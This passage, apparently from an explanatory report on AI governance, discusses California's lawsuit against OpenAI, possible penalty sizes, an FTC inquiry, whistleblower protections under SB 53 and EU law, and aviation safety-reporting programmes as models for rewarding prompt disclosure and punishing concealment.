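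OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. In an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI may have been unusually open with the public and still have withheld what the state asked for. No court has ruled on any of the claims, but a court can order a company to produce evidence, which an evaluator working by invitation cannot do.

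California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the $500,000 or more that OpenAI says it spends each day reviewing its records for past incidents. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models, which could cost far more than the penalties.

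The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, is also investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An official confirmed the industry-wide inquiry, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the new federal Super Intelligence Force, whose job is to keep the United States ahead in AI, which could make him more reluctant to slow down a leading company.

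### Employees who report

Investigators often need insiders to tell them where to look. California's justice department encouraged anyone with relevant information to come forward when it announced the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than either auditors (10%) or the federal securities regulator (7%). Of the employees whose names were known, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. In health care, where US law can give a whistleblower a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of frauds. The difference suggests that rewards help, although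 health-care fraud may also be easier for staff to recognise.

SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law by the developer to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality.

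In the EU, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It lets workers report directly to an authority, and an employer that then dismisses them must prove it had another reason. At the wholesaler, however, a clerk who told the bank about the ten-minute suspension would be reporting a breach of a company rule, which may not break any law. She could therefore have no legal protection, even if the bank would want her to report it.

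### Why punishment can encourage silence

Companies sometimes argue that heavy penalties will make everyone hide their mistakes. The choice resembles an auditor's between an honest report and a false one. If L is what a company loses by reporting a breach, S what it loses if someone discovers a breach it hid, and q the probability of discovery, reporting pays when

L < qS.

In the Medicare case, q may have been close to zero. Making every fine ten times larger might deter some breaches, but it wouldn't give the company more reason to report one, because L and S would both grow tenfold. A regulator can change the company's decision by reducing the penalty for prompt reports, raising the penalty for silence, or making discovery more likely.

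Aviation has long experience with leniency toward people who report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has received the reports instead and removed the names. The FAA will generally not suspend a pilot or impose a fine for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

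In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, promised them confidentiality and stopped punishing them for the mistakes they reported, though it could still punish anyone who failed to report. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, writes that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. That rise is far too large to reflect an increase in mistakes. It doesn't prove that flying became safer, and because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

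Companies are a harder case than pilots and controllers, since they may profit from the violation they report. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed to the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, which would normally have spared the airline a fine, but let Southwest keep flying the uninspected aircraft, some of which had cracks, for several days. Two FAA inspectors told Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

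The objection therefore gives some reason not to punish every reported mistake, but little reason not to punish concealment. Australia seems to be moving towards a similar distinction, since it expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. Southwest's case suggests that the protection should end if the company keeps running the faulty system. The wholesaler's bank could write the same terms into its contract. If the wholesaler reports a suspended rule within 24 hours and repairs the fault, it would only have to repay the customer. But if the bank discovers the suspension itself, it could stop accepting payments from the agent.
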